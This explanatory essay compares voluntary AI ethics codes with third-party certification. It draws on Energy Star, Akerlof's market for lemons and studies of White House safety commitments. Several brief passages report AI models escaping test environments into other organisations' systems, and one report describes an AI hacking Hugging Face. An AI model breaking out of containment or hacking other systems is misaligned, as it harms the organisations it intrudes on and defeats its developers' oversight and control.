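# Certification of AI systems against trustworthiness criteria, compared with voluntary ethics codes

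## What is the difference between an ethics code and a certificate?

An ethics code for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published set of principles or commitments on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. An organisation adopts it voluntarily, and nobody outside the organisation checks compliance. Companies, governments and professional bodies have issued many such codes since about 2016. A certificate is a formal attestation, issued by a certifier only after an assessment, that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) ask how outsiders know whether an organisation and its AI systems meet the ethical standards it professes. Codes and certificates both respond to that question.

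An imaginary vendor sells employers a CV-screening system. The software scores each CV submitted for a job and gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist. Candidates never see their scores, and the recruiter cannot tell from the names and scores on the list whether the software marks down, for example, women or people who took two years off work to look after a parent.

### Code and certificate compared

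The vendor could publish a code in which it promises to treat all candidates fairly, or apply for a certificate that covers fairness.

| | Ethics code | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements? | The vendor, or a body whose principles the vendor signs | The owner of the certification scheme |
| Who checks them? | The vendor's own staff, if anyone | An assessor, on whose findings the certifier decides |
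| What evidence must the vendor produce? | None | Whatever the scheme prescribes: test results, records, access for inspectors |
| What follows from failure? | Criticism, if anyone finds out | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |

A vendor that writes its own code also decides what "fairly" means in it, and can rewrite the passage if that meaning becomes inconvenient. Under a certification scheme, that power belongs to the scheme's owner, which may be a public authority, a trade association or a certifier. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a scheme as the rules and procedures that describe the objects for assessment, identify the requirements and provide the method. The definition does not oblige the owner to choose demanding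 requirements.

The evidence behind certificates varies just as much. Cihon and colleagues point out that an assessment can be anything from a reading of the application papers to an audit of systems and processes. A certificate that rests only on the applicant's paperwork is not much stronger than an ethics code.

A vendor that breaks its own ethics code may also break discrimination law, but that law applies whether or not the vendor has a code. Critics use the term "ethics washing" when an organisation advertises principles it does not act on. A certifier, by contrast, can suspend or revoke a certificate, although this hurts the vendor only if customers or regulators care about the certificate. ISO/IEC note that the assurance a certificate conveys is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so a candidate whom certified software wrongly rejects has no claim based on the certificate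 alone.

### Who does what

In certification, an applicant seeks a certificate, an assessor examines the evidence, a certifier grants the certificate, and an audience relies on it. For Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products and buildings, the applicant might be a manufacturer that wants the label on a refrigerator. The assessor is a laboratory that measures how much electricity the refrigerator uses. The certifier is a certification body that reviews the laboratory's data and reports the models that meet the specification to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The audience is shoppers. According to ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification*, the laboratories and certification bodies need the EPA's recognition, and separate bodies accredit them. The EPA has long run the scheme, but the Department of Energy will have taken it over completely by July 2027, according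 to the 2026 status update on EPA's *ENERGY STAR* page.

Checks continue after the refrigerator goes on sale. Under ENERGY STAR's rules, certification bodies choose some labelled models for retesting, up to half of them from the EPA's nominations and the rest at random. Models that fail face disqualification. ISO/IEC call this repeated assessment "surveillance". Publishing an ethics code does not subject a company to any comparable checks or penalties.

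People often use "conformity assessment" and "audit" as if they meant certification. Conformity assessment is the general term, which ISO/IEC define as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It includes testing, inspection, certification and a supplier's own declaration. In an audit, the auditor gathers information about the object, evaluates how far it meets the requirements and reports the findings to the vendor who paid for them, who may do nothing with them. For certification, someone must then review the findings and decide whether they demonstrate conformity, and the certifier must issue a statement confirming that they do.

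One level above certification, an accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. Accreditation does not cover the individual products that the laboratory or certifier assesses, such as a particular refrigerator.

### Who signs

The type of assessment depends on the assessor's relationship to the system being assessed. A vendor that tests its own CV-screening system carries out a first-party assessment. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, so does a consultant who acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control. An employer that tests the system before buying it carries out a second-party assessment, because the employer has a user's interest in the result. A third party must be independent of the vendor and have no such interest.

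ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for attestation by third parties and call a supplier's own attestation a "declaration". Cihon and colleagues use "certification" more broadly, to include self-certification, in which the applicant is also the certifier. They see this as a conflict of interest that audits and legal liability can sometimes offset. The broader usage is common, so a buyer who reads that a product "is certified" still has to ask whether the supplier or a third party certified it.

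Energy Star's own history shows why. Until about 2010, most manufacturers certified their products themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, tested this arrangement for its report *Energy Star Program* (2010). It set up four fake manufacturers and submitted 20 products that did not exist. Fifteen obtained the label, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a computer monitor that was approved within 30 minutes. The programme rejected two products and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

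The programme had asked for independent verification of only four of the 20 products. In two of those cases the check worked, because the programme itself had chosen the firm that did the verifying. In another, the investigators got past it by certifying that their product met a safety standard for ozone. The exercise shows that applicants could get the government's logo with little checking of their claims. GAO tested only the application process, not the later checks on products already on sale, so we cannot tell from the exercise how many real products carried false labels.

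Energy Star has since stopped letting manufacturers declare their own products compliant. In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the New World of ENERGY STAR* describes the change from the manufacturers' side. Every product is now independently tested and certified, and by its own count Energy Star has more than twenty certification bodies and over 500 recognised laboratories.

### What the certificate is about

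It is easier to tell what a certificate covers for a refrigerator than for AI, because an AI certificate may concern a system, a development process, a person or an organisation.

For the CV-screening vendor, a system certificate would cover the software itself, preferably a named version in a named use. It would address how accurately the software ranks candidates and whether it gives equally qualified men and women similar scores. A process certificate would cover how the vendor makes the software, such as where it gets training data and what tests it runs before each release. Similarly, ENERGY STAR explains that a "Plant Certifier" for factory-built homes makes sure that the factory has systems in place to build efficient homes consistently.

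The person could be one of the vendor's engineers or the assessor. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, suggested in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that the firms and individual professionals who check AI systems could themselves obtain certificates as evidence of their expertise.

An organisational certificate would cover how the vendor runs itself, such as who is responsible for the risks of its products, what training its staff receive and how it handles complaints. Assessors of organisations often use a management-system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. These standards set requirements for how an organisation manages its processes, not for how well a given system must perform.

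Certifying an organisation therefore does not certify its systems. The vendor might hold regular risk reviews, keep good records, put a director in charge of fairness and deserve its certificate, while the current release of its software still ranks women too low. Equally, a three-person firm with no written procedures might sell a fair system. A buyer needs to look up the "scope of attestation", which is the ISO/IEC term for the range or characteristics of the objects that the attestation covers. An employer who sees only the word "certified" under the product's name in a brochure may well assume that a certificate for the vendor's management also covers its software.

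### Trustworthiness and trust

In AI policy the quality at issue usually goes by the name of trustworthiness. One influential definition comes from an expert group that the European Commission convened, and which received more than 500 comments on its first draft. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it:

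- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and humans keep proper control of the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, looks after their quality and integrity, and allows only legitimate access;
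- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all, regardless of disability;
- societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and its makers take the environment and other living beings into account;
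- accountability: someone is responsible for the system and its outcomes, auditors can assess the algorithms, data and design, and people can obtain redress.

A requirement on one of these matters becomes a trustworthiness criterion once a system or its maker has to meet it to obtain a certificate. The listed matters involve more than one of the four possible objects of certification. An assessor can check the CV-screening software for bias and unreliability, but oversight depends largely on whether the recruiter reads the rejected CVs. Redress depends on the vendor and the employer, since the software itself cannot give a candidate a second hearing. A certificate for any single object can therefore cover only part of what the expert group meant by trustworthy.

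*Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is an attitude that a user may or may not take towards it. Its review of 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with AI ethics principles found that they often blurred the two. Users can trust a system too much or too little. A recruiter who discards everyone below tenth place because the scores look precise may be overtrusting the software, while one who ignores a sound ranking trusts it too little. Trust is "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do.

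Certificates directly affect trust, for better or worse. Real firms asked to buy from two of the fake companies in the GAO investigation, which had no products, because the companies appeared on Energy Star's list of partners. Duenser and Douglas would class this as procedural trust, which people place in a set of rules and checks instead of in their own knowledge of the other party. Such trust can develop when both sides accept the rules as legitimate. It can also backfire, since people may credit the rules for good conduct and think no better of whoever follows them.

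Trust also applies to a particular subject or task. Someone may trust a medical system's advice on medicine but have no reason to trust it on law. An employer's good grounds for trusting the CV-screening system with applications for warehouse work are not grounds for trusting it with applications from surgeons.

### Using a code to write the criteria

Ethics codes and certificates can be used together. A code can supply the goals that a certificate's criteria then spell out, and Cihon and colleagues list voluntary ethics principles among the criteria that certifiers could use. The ISO/IEC vocabulary also allows this, because it defines a "specified requirement" as any need or expectation that someone has stated, in general terms or in detail.

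The European guidelines included a list of assessment questions. The expert group tested the list with outside organisations in the second half of 2019 and presented a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. Developers and users of AI systems use it as a checklist, and the European Commission describes it as a self-assessment tool. It falls between a code and a certificate because it is more specific than a principle, but the developer answers the questions and no certifier reviews the answers.

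Before a system could be certified against the guidelines, someone would have to settle many questions they leave open. For example, the guidelines require AI systems to avoid unfair bias. For the CV-screening system, a scheme owner might turn this into a rule that, among equally qualified candidates, the share of women shortlisted may be no more than a stated margin below the share of men. The owner would have to choose the margin, define "equally qualified", name the other groups to compare, and specify a set of test CVs and a laboratory that the vendor does not control. People who accept the principle may still disagree about every one of these choices.

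In early 2023, CDEI spoke to experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and medical devices. It found that certification was consistently among the last parts of the system to mature, because principles, standards and methods of assessment all had to develop first.

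## What have voluntary ethics codes achieved?

Ethics codes for AI were plentiful long before anyone could certify a system against them. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles or values for developing and using AI, according to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). The count comes from a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They found that the documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant and how to put them into practice.

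Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the resemblance between AI codes and medical ethics was misleading. It had seemed a good sign for AI because principles have shaped how doctors behave. Medical ethics has four classic principles: respect the patient's autonomy, do good, do no harm and be just. A review he cites found that many AI codes had arrived at nearly the same list. The European expert group behind the guidelines for trustworthy AI also started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions.

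### Why principles work better in medicine

Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of protecting the patient's health, and law and professional codes add a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, and the people a system affects may want something quite different from what the people who pay for it want. For instance, a vendor of CV-screening software sells to employers, not to the candidates who are rejected. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure, but strict regulation keeps profit from overriding the patient's welfare, and in 2019 AI had no comparable body of law.

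Medicine has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and American research rules of the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and has grown into detailed guidance on many practices and technologies. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. The codes of ethics of two large professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), are short and theoretical by comparison. Developers may also never see the harm they cause, which can rarely be traced to one person's decision.

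In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents turn principles into rules for daily work. A clinician seldom reasons directly from "do no harm" and instead follows a hospital policy that already takes it into account. AI developers have to work out the policy themselves, without a proven method. Reasonable people defend different meanings of "fairness", and these lead to different products. Even when people agree on a principle, each step from it to a technical requirement needs its own justification. Mittelstadt concludes that the consensus on principles hides deep political and ethical disagreement.

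Medicine and AI also differ in accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice claim. The ACM and IEEE can expel a member, but software developers in most countries need no licence, so the expelled member can keep working.

This comparison shows that medicine's success is a poor reason to expect AI codes to succeed, but judging whether they have failed requires evidence about developers and companies. Mittelstadt does not want to abandon principles. His proposals include binding accountability structures, independent ethical audits, and licences for developers of high-risk systems such as police facial recognition.

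### What has changed since 2019

Accountability has changed the most. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of some AI systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. These duties already apply to the most powerful general-purpose models. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which has a reason to stress the shortcomings of other approaches because it argues for certification, but the paper credits the law with progress here.

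Developers also face lawsuits. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The claimants argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously. If they win, a court will have held a developer accountable for something no employee told the system to do.

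There has been some progress on methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a framework for managing AI risks, and international standards on testing are in preparation. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues find that auditing tools tend to cover only a single stage of a system's life.

AI developers still have no common professional history after seven years, although the hacking incidents of 2026 could influence AI the way research scandals influenced medicine. The aims of companies and of the people their systems affect have changed least. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a market that still rewards speed and user engagement.

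### Do codes change what developers decide?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of work situations that called for an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when deciding, and found that it had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

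Participants only stated what they would do in imagined situations. Virtuous answers are easy to give on a questionnaire, so this kind of test should, if anything, exaggerate a code's influence, which makes the null result more convincing. On the other hand, members of the control group may already have known the code or learned the same norms in their training, in which case a reminder would have made little difference. A sample of 168 people could also miss a small effect, and the experiment could not detect influence that builds up over a career or depends on a manager who takes the code seriously. Murphy-Hill himself told NC State (2018), the team's university, that it was admirable for the ACM to keep a robust, up-to-date code.

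*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists several more studies in support of the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, on unethical behaviour at work in general. It found that having a code made no discernible difference unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

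McNamara and colleagues also asked whether news stories might influence people's decisions, since the code had not. According to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website about software engineering research, participants who knew of a real story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample for this comparison was very small, and people who follow such stories may already be more scrupulous.

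Developers don't have the authority to make many of the decisions that matter. In a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher and economist Jan Gogoll and his colleagues separate the ethical questions an engineer can settle from those that belong to business ethics. An engineer at the CV-screening vendor can test whether the software marks down women, but management decides whether to delay a release because of the result.

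### Have companies kept their promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated sound and images.

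Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and gave a company one point for each indicator it had publicly shown it met. For example, a company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

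The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple last with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were closer to the commitments.

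Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper reports an average of 17% for this commitment in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only 17% is possible, because 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

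A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company might guard its model weights well without disclosing how, since the details could help a thief.

The scores can also overstate companies' performance. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which nobody inspected.

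The study also has no baseline. Every company reported what its models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The 53% therefore measures how much of the promised conduct was visible at the end of 2024, but we can't tell how much of it the commitments caused. Wang and colleagues partly blame the commitments for the shortfall, because they were often vague and had no monitoring mechanism. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit the kind of company that signs, and allow the public to verify the result.

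### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a new voluntary code, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, and senior executives of Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

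The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems.
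2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The 2023 commitments already included red-teaming by outsiders, but the accord goes further and calls for an outside check on the company's own controls. Its signatories have accepted, at least on paper, that a company should not be the only judge of its own safety work. This check is much weaker than certification. According to the text that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Because the company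 decides what is intended, it could pass with modest controls that work. The auditor reports to the board, and nobody grants or refuses a certificate based on the report. The accord also does not specify who counts as independent.

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also said the companies would be "policing each other". He spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for the four steps to become law later.

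In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to, so anyone measuring the accord's effect will face the same difficulty as Wang and colleagues. The experts Rugaber and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, given the recent hacking incidents.

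### Ethics washing

*Who Speaks for Ethics? (2025)* describes ethics washing as "using ethical language to deflect criticism without substantive change". By this definition, the charge includes a motive as well as inaction. Outsiders can sometimes show that a company has made no substantive change, but it is much harder to prove that the company adopted ethical language to deflect criticism.

Mittelstadt reports critics' charge that companies publish principles to delay regulation and to steer debate towards abstract problems and technical solutions. He finds this difficult to dismiss, because a company that signs a code without enforceable obligations gives up nothing and can improve its reputation at once. A code can also delay regulation when the people who wrote it are sincere, since it gives policymakers a reason to wait. The 2026 accord fits this pattern in one respect, because Trump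 opposes federal legislation on AI and praised the companies' self-policing when he announced the accord. But the text also mentions possible future laws, which would be odd if it were meant to prevent them.

How companies treat their ethics staff is better evidence than the principles they publish. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety teams under commercial pressure. Some of that work may have continued elsewhere in these companies, but outsiders could not easily tell, because published principles don't show how many people, if any, work on them.

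Voluntary codes have not won companies the public's trust. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts surveyed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Neither poll shows whether trust would be lower without the codes.

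### What codes do well

Voluntary codes are quick to adopt and easy to revise. The White House secured commitments from 15 companies within about two months in 2023, while the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, was still taking effect in stages in 2026. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which left out most of what a company behind the leaders might build. By September, the White House had changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, without the amendment a law would have needed.

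Despite their criticism, Wang and colleagues list further advantages of voluntary measures. Companies can try different ways of meeting a goal, aim higher than avoiding legal trouble, and use the same approach in countries with different laws.

Codes have given people with very different interests a common set of terms. Mittelstadt grants that codes focus public debate on the same issues and make developers aware of them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues likewise credit the past decade of work on responsible AI with producing a shared vocabulary and better methods for finding and reducing risks.

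The vocabulary of voluntary codes is useful to anyone who later writes criteria for a certificate. Wang and colleagues built their whole rubric from sentences in the 2023 commitments, so even a loosely worded code can be a starting point for an outside assessment. But they had to decide for themselves what "protecting children" required, and such vague wording largely caused the initial disagreement between the two scorers.

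Finally, a public promise gives others grounds to criticize a company that doesn't keep it. Because Apple signed the commitments, journalists can report that it showed evidence for only four of 30 points. Mittelstadt warns that a risk to reputation matters only as long as the public remembers, but legal risk can last longer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. The legal risk depends on the promise's wording, because it is far easier to show that a company never hired an outside auditor than that it failed to "advance privacy".

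## Why would certification work better than a code?

An employer choosing between CV-screening systems will probably find that every vendor promises fairness. One vendor may have spent a year testing for bias while another copied the promise from a competitor's website, but the two promises look the same. Cihon and colleagues base their case for certification on this information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more than the buyer about the product. They argue that an unverified ethics code does not help buyers judge whether a system is trustworthy, because a careless firm can easily copy it. A claim that someone has checked is harder to copy, so it helps buyers tell careful firms from careless ones.

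### What buyers cannot see

Before the purchase, the employer has a "selection problem" because it must find a vendor whose software is fair. Afterwards it has a "monitoring problem" because it must find out whether the vendor is keeping to the agreement, for instance by retesting the software after each update. Either problem lets a vendor charge for care it has not taken. Cihon and colleagues consider both problems acute for AI because the systems are complex and opaque, and users typically lack the data and expertise to understand them.

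Some qualities, called credence attributes, become visible only over many observations. Bias is one of them. Suppose hiring software shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. An employer with 50 applicants of each sex would see about 15 men and 12 women on the shortlist, a gap that could easily be chance. An assessor who ran 5,000 test CVs for each sex would see about 1,500 men and 1,200 women, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. Privacy protection and explainability are also credence attributes if the buyer needs them to hold across a wide range of uses.

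Only someone with inside information can check Potemkin attributes, which are named after the sham villages of Russian legend. An outsider could not discover them even with unlimited test CVs. They include how thoroughly the vendor tested the system before release and whether it followed its own ethical standards during development. Cihon and colleagues put security in both categories. Outside testers may break into a system, but if they fail, they have learned little about how carefully the vendor built it.

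The distinction affects how far buyers can trust a seller's own claims. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2004), in *The Quality of Audits*, apply it to food. If a company lies about contamination, a consumer group or competitor with a laboratory may find out, and the company would then lose what it had invested in its brand. That risk makes its promises fairly believable. But no laboratory can detect animal welfare or organic farming in the finished product, so a liar risks very little and even an honest seller cannot prove its honesty alone. Someone has to inspect the farm or, for AI, the vendor's records.

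### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how this kind of ignorance can drive good products out of a market. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

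In Akerlof's numerical version, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer. Since that is always less than p, nobody buys anything, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

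Codes and certificates are easier to compare in an example with two kinds of AI vendor. Half the vendors sell trustworthy systems, which buyers value at 100 and which cost the vendor 80, because testing and good data are expensive. The other half sell systems that buyers value at 40 and that cost the vendor 30. If buyers could tell the systems apart, both kinds would sell, with a gain of 20 on each trustworthy system and 10 on each of the others.

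Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

At that price a trustworthy vendor loses 10 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Buyers realise that only the other vendors remain, and the price drops to 40. The gain of 20 on each trustworthy system is lost. Akerlof counts this loss of legitimate business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

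An ethics code does not help the trustworthy vendors in this example. If they publish one, the untrustworthy ones will too, and buyers will go back to offering 70. If two-thirds or more of the vendors were trustworthy, though, the average value would be at least 80, and the trustworthy ones could stay in business without a code or a certificate.

Legal penalties for false claims can deter untrustworthy vendors from copying a code. Arguedas and Blanco (2014), in *On Fraud and Certification of Corporate Social Responsibility*, model a market in which firms can pretend to be responsible, and consumers' belief in such claims depends on the expected fines for fraud. In the example above, an untrustworthy vendor that buyers believed would gain 60 by selling at 100 instead of 40. If the authorities caught one liar in ten, the fine would have to be 600, six times the system's price, to offset that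 gain.

### Adding a certificate

Suppose vendors can now apply for a certificate at a cost of c, which covers the fee and the work of preparing for the assessment. Trustworthy vendors always pass, and the others pass with probability f. Uncertified systems sell at 40, because buyers assume that a trustworthy vendor would have applied. Stahl and Strausz (2017) similarly argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that certification that sellers pay for is informative even when a seller does not use it.

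The certificate separates the two kinds of vendor completely if it meets two conditions:

- **Trustworthy vendors apply.** If they are the only applicants, buyers pay 100 for a certified system. A trustworthy vendor then earns 100 − 80 − c, so it stays in the market as long as c is no more than 20.
- **The others do not.** An untrustworthy vendor that does not apply earns 40 − 30 = 10. If it applies, it sells at 100 with probability f and at 40 otherwise, so it can expect to earn 100f + 40(1 − f) − 30 − c, which comes to 10 + 60f − c. Applying is not worthwhile if c is at least 60f.

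The cost therefore has to lie between 60f and 20.

| Chance that an untrustworthy vendor passes (f) | Lowest cost that deters it (60f) | Highest cost a trustworthy vendor can bear | Costs that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 20 | 6 to 20 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 20 | 12 to 20 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 20 | exactly 20 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | none |

When f is above 1/3, any cost high enough to deter the untrustworthy vendors also drives out the trustworthy ones.

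A certificate can still be useful if some untrustworthy vendors get it. If f is 0.2 and the certificate costs 5, everyone applies. With ten vendors of each kind, all ten trustworthy vendors and two untrustworthy ones pass, so a certified system is worth 90 on average. Trustworthy vendors earn 90 − 80 − 5 = 5 and stay in business. At f = 0.5, the average value falls to 80, which leaves trustworthy vendors nothing to pay for the certificate. At f = 1, everyone passes, buyers again pay 70, and the certificate is no better than a code. Certification's advantage over a code therefore depends on how accurate the assessment is.

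Cost matters too, even when the assessment is accurate. At c = 20, trustworthy vendors stay but only break even, because the cost of certification cancels their entire gain from returning to the market. Cheap retakes are also dangerous. If one fee covers three independent attempts, each with a pass rate of 0.2, an untrustworthy vendor has a 49% chance of passing at least once, well above the limit of one-third.

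Finally, buyers have to want what the certificate confirms, and employers may care less about fairness than candidates do. If employers valued fair software at only 75, trustworthy vendors could not cover their costs of 80 even with a perfect, free certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that many purchasing decisions depend on price, convenience, speed or brand. They want procurement rules, insurers and investors to take certificates into account, so that certification matters even to buyers who would otherwise ignore it.

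### When the certificate is wrong

Cihon and colleagues call the certificate the symbol and conformity with the criteria the substance. "Symbol-substance decoupling" occurs when a vendor holds a certificate without meeting the criteria, or meets the criteria but is refused a certificate. The worked example allowed only for wrongly granted certificates. If one trustworthy applicant in ten failed the assessment and could not sell its system, trustworthy vendors would pay at most 18 for an assessment instead of 20.

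Cihon and colleagues take several remedies from research on certification in other industries. Assessors should be qualified and independent, and should gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. They should also assess continuously, so that the certificate stays up to date.

The assessment should not be too burdensome, or firms that meet the criteria may decline to apply. Autor's (2004) economics lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, illustrate this with an art market in which buyers value every painting at one and a half times what it is worth to the seller. A $5,000 appraisal makes sense only for paintings worth at least $10,000 to the seller, and cheaper paintings don't sell, even if they are genuine. A high certification fee could similarly shut out a small vendor with fair software. Keeping the burden low conflicts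 with the previous remedies, since independent and continuous assessment is expensive.

Failing certification should be costly for the applicant. In the worked example, take f = 0.4 and a certificate that costs 15. An untrustworthy vendor can expect to gain 60 × 0.4 = 24 by applying, which is more than the fee, so it applies. If failing also costs it 15 in lost business, it faces an expected loss of 0.6 × 15 = 9, which together with the fee cancels the gain. A penalty can make up for some inaccuracy, but only if customers hear about the failure and care. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a scheme may have to promote itself for this reason. The penalty would also fall on trustworthy vendors that fail by mistake.

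A certificate can become false even if the product doesn't change. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) examines the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, under which the CE mark covers the security of digital products. The paper argues that AI agents have changed what attackers can do, but the law has no mechanism to account for this, so products keep a mark they no longer deserve. According to the paper, such a mark is worse than none because it shifts the risk to the buyers least able to see it.

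Whether that is right depends on what buyers know. In the worked example, buyers know f and pay less when they cannot rely on the certificate, so they are not cheated on average. Buyers who mistakenly trust the certificate pay 100 for a system worth 40, whereas without one they would at least have been cautious.

### When the criteria are wrong

A vendor can also meet every criterion without achieving what the scheme was for, which Cihon and colleagues call "means-ends decoupling". They describe three mistakes that lead to it:

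1. The criteria may not suit the circumstances. A rule that requires developers to use a particular demographically diverse dataset will hold systems back once a better dataset appears.
2. The criteria may solve one problem and cause another. If a performance standard can be met only with more computing power, energy use goes up. This is known as the "waterbed effect", since pressing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.
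3. The criteria may be so rigid that they keep applicants from finding better solutions.

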